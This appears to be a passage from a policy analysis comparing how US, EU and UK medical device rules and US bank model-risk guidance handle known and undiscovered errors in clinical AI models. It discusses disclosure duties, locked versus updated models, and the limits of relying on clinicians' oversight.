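The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about assessing the risks of generative AI devices, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The FDA plans to draft guidance in fiscal 2027.

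### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will treat most clinical decision support as high-risk. EU device law usually requires an outside body to approve software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the Act classes AI devices that need such approval as high-risk. The EU has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems,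 on quality management, had appeared by then. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for delaying the duties without making substantial changes.

Several articles of the Act bear on recurring errors:

- Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell a system, to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take measures against them.
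- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they also have to give performance for specific groups of people.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
- Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
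- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life.

A provider that knows its model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over would therefore have to disclose this. These duties are harder to apply to a weakness that nobody has discovered, such as one in patients with a rare bone disease. Providers must identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, but because the standards are missing, it is unclear how small a subgroup they have to test.

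The Act does not require a specific test of whether instructions work. Providers must test their systems to find suitable safety measures, and a regulator could read that as including human oversight measures. But a provider could satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear interface, an override button and a paragraph about automation bias. The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

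If a provider has reason to think that its system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. A hospital that has reason to think a system poses a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. As with the US definition of a malfunction, whether an error counts as a breach depends largely on what the provider declared. An error that the instructions disclose may be a known limitation instead, unless the remaining risk is unacceptable.

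The European Union's 2026 amendment makes it easier to look for subgroup errors. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict safeguards. The amendment extended this permission to deployers, so a hospital can use such data in its own audit when strictly necessary. The amendment also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee a sufficient level.

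The EU AI Act's exemption for older systems gives manufacturers a reason to leave models frozen. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties generally do not cover a system that was on the market before they began to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A model sold before August 2028 could therefore stay exempt until it undergoes a major repair or redesign. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those used in many public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 regardless.

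Device law still applies to all of these products. Under it, manufacturers should first reduce a risk through design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. The AI Act sets a similar order. A manufacturer that could cheaply repair a known error should therefore not just warn users about it.

Medical devices could still leave the AI Act's high-risk regime. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendment kept them in it. The industry association MedTech Europe said in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the list of product laws through which the Act applies to devices. Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned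 in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform would remove medical devices from the Act. The duties planned for August 2028, as now written, may therefore never apply to medical devices.

### Surveillance and safety cases in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, regulations on monitoring medical devices after sale took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers need a plan for collecting and assessing evidence about each device. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and less time for a death or a serious threat to public health.

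Manufacturers also have to report a significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. EU device law has a similar rule. Such rules can reveal that a device is wearing out, but a frozen model may make the same error at a steady rate from its first day. If that rate is no higher than the manufacturer expected, there is no increase to report.

England's National Health Service (NHS) makes more direct use of safety cases. Its standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. The 2018 versions of both require a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The manufacturer and the hospital each write a report, so the hospital has to consider how the software could cause harm in its own setting.

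These standards come closest to requiring evidence that a warning works. If a hospital lists staff training as its protection against a hazard, the training counts as a safety measure, and the hospital must verify that it is effective. The standards do not prescribe how, so a hospital might compare decisions before and after the training, or it might accept completion of the course as sufficient. Neither standard specifically requires a search for errors by subgroup, so the hazard log may contain only the hazards that the safety officer and colleagues think of.

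The MHRA is also reconsidering its approach to generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that British and American officials at an industry conference in Boston discussed rules better suited to generative AI products.

### Models in US banks

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for much longer than most hospitals have. US supervisors issued influential guidance on these risks in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Three agencies issued the new guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

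The agencies recommend that banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened. If a bank finds material errors, or persistent deviations beyond its own limits, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies do not specifically mention subgroups, but a credit model could stay within its overall limit while consistently underestimating defaults in one subgroup, such as new restaurants.

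The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that users benefit from understanding a model's limitations and from supplementing its output with other information. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the agencies recommend telling the people concerned about its limitations and considering restrictions on its use. They do not ask banks to test whether users then make better decisions.

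Two ideas from bank regulation would be useful in hospitals. One is "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. The other is to assess the risk of all a bank's models together, because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time. Hospital audits usually examine one model at a time and could miss errors that a risk score shares with the software meant to check it.

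The guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is not binding. The bulletin states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own).

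The agency later published a framework to help its examiners assess those systems (OCC, 2026). The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026. It suggests stricter controls and more direct human oversight where a failure would have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

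### Locking or planned updating

The earlier argument about validation also applies to the regulatory case for locking a model. A safety case, a usability test and a warning about elderly patients each describe one version of the model, and may be out of date once it changes. Habli and colleagues make the related point that adaptive systems can change the clinical environment and so undermine the assumptions in their own safety case.

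The argument for planned updates is that locking a model also preserves its errors. If a manufacturer knows how to fix an error, it should not have to leave patients exposed to it during a full new review. Under a change control plan, the manufacturer also commits to its tests before seeing the results, so it cannot lower the standard for a disappointing update. But the FDA reviews the plan, not each resulting model, so a weak test could let through a series of versions that each introduce new errors on other cases.

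These approaches are compatible because a manufacturer can keep each version locked until a tested replacement is ready. However, none of the rules described here sets a fixed deadline for correcting a known error that falls within the manufacturer's declared performance. A regulator can intervene if the risk becomes unacceptable, but otherwise the manufacturer largely decides when to correct the error.

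### The assumption that users can compensate

Many of these rules give weight to the person who reviews the model's advice. The US exemption for decision support depends on this review, and the AI Act makes human oversight a separate duty. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposed in its discussion paper to judge generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports the general approach. By the first measure, a device that only advises a doctor would rank as less risky than one that acts alone.

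Habli and colleagues object to relying on clinicians as a safeguard. They argue that if clinicians work out their own view of each case, the model adds little, and if they accept its advice blindly, they are not a safeguard. The experiments with wrong advice support part of this objection, since many participants followed errors that they avoided when working alone.

A defender of the rules could reply that oversight is only one layer of protection. Manufacturers must also reduce risks through design before they rely on warnings, and must monitor the results. This is a good answer where a repair or an automatic check is available. It is weaker when a frozen model has an error that nobody can repair soon, because the user may be almost the only protection left.

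Some field evidence supports oversight. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could consult the original family records, partly compensated for wrong scores. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers support and authority. A regulator could interpret this as including time and independent information, but the duty would be much clearer if the article mentioned both explicitly.

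Knowing the error pattern also weakens the dilemma that Habli and colleagues describe, between checking everything and checking nothing. Clinicians can instead check the cases that they know need their own judgement. As in the earlier worked example, this helps only if they recognise those cases and judge them better than the model does, and the rules mostly do not require tests of either ability.
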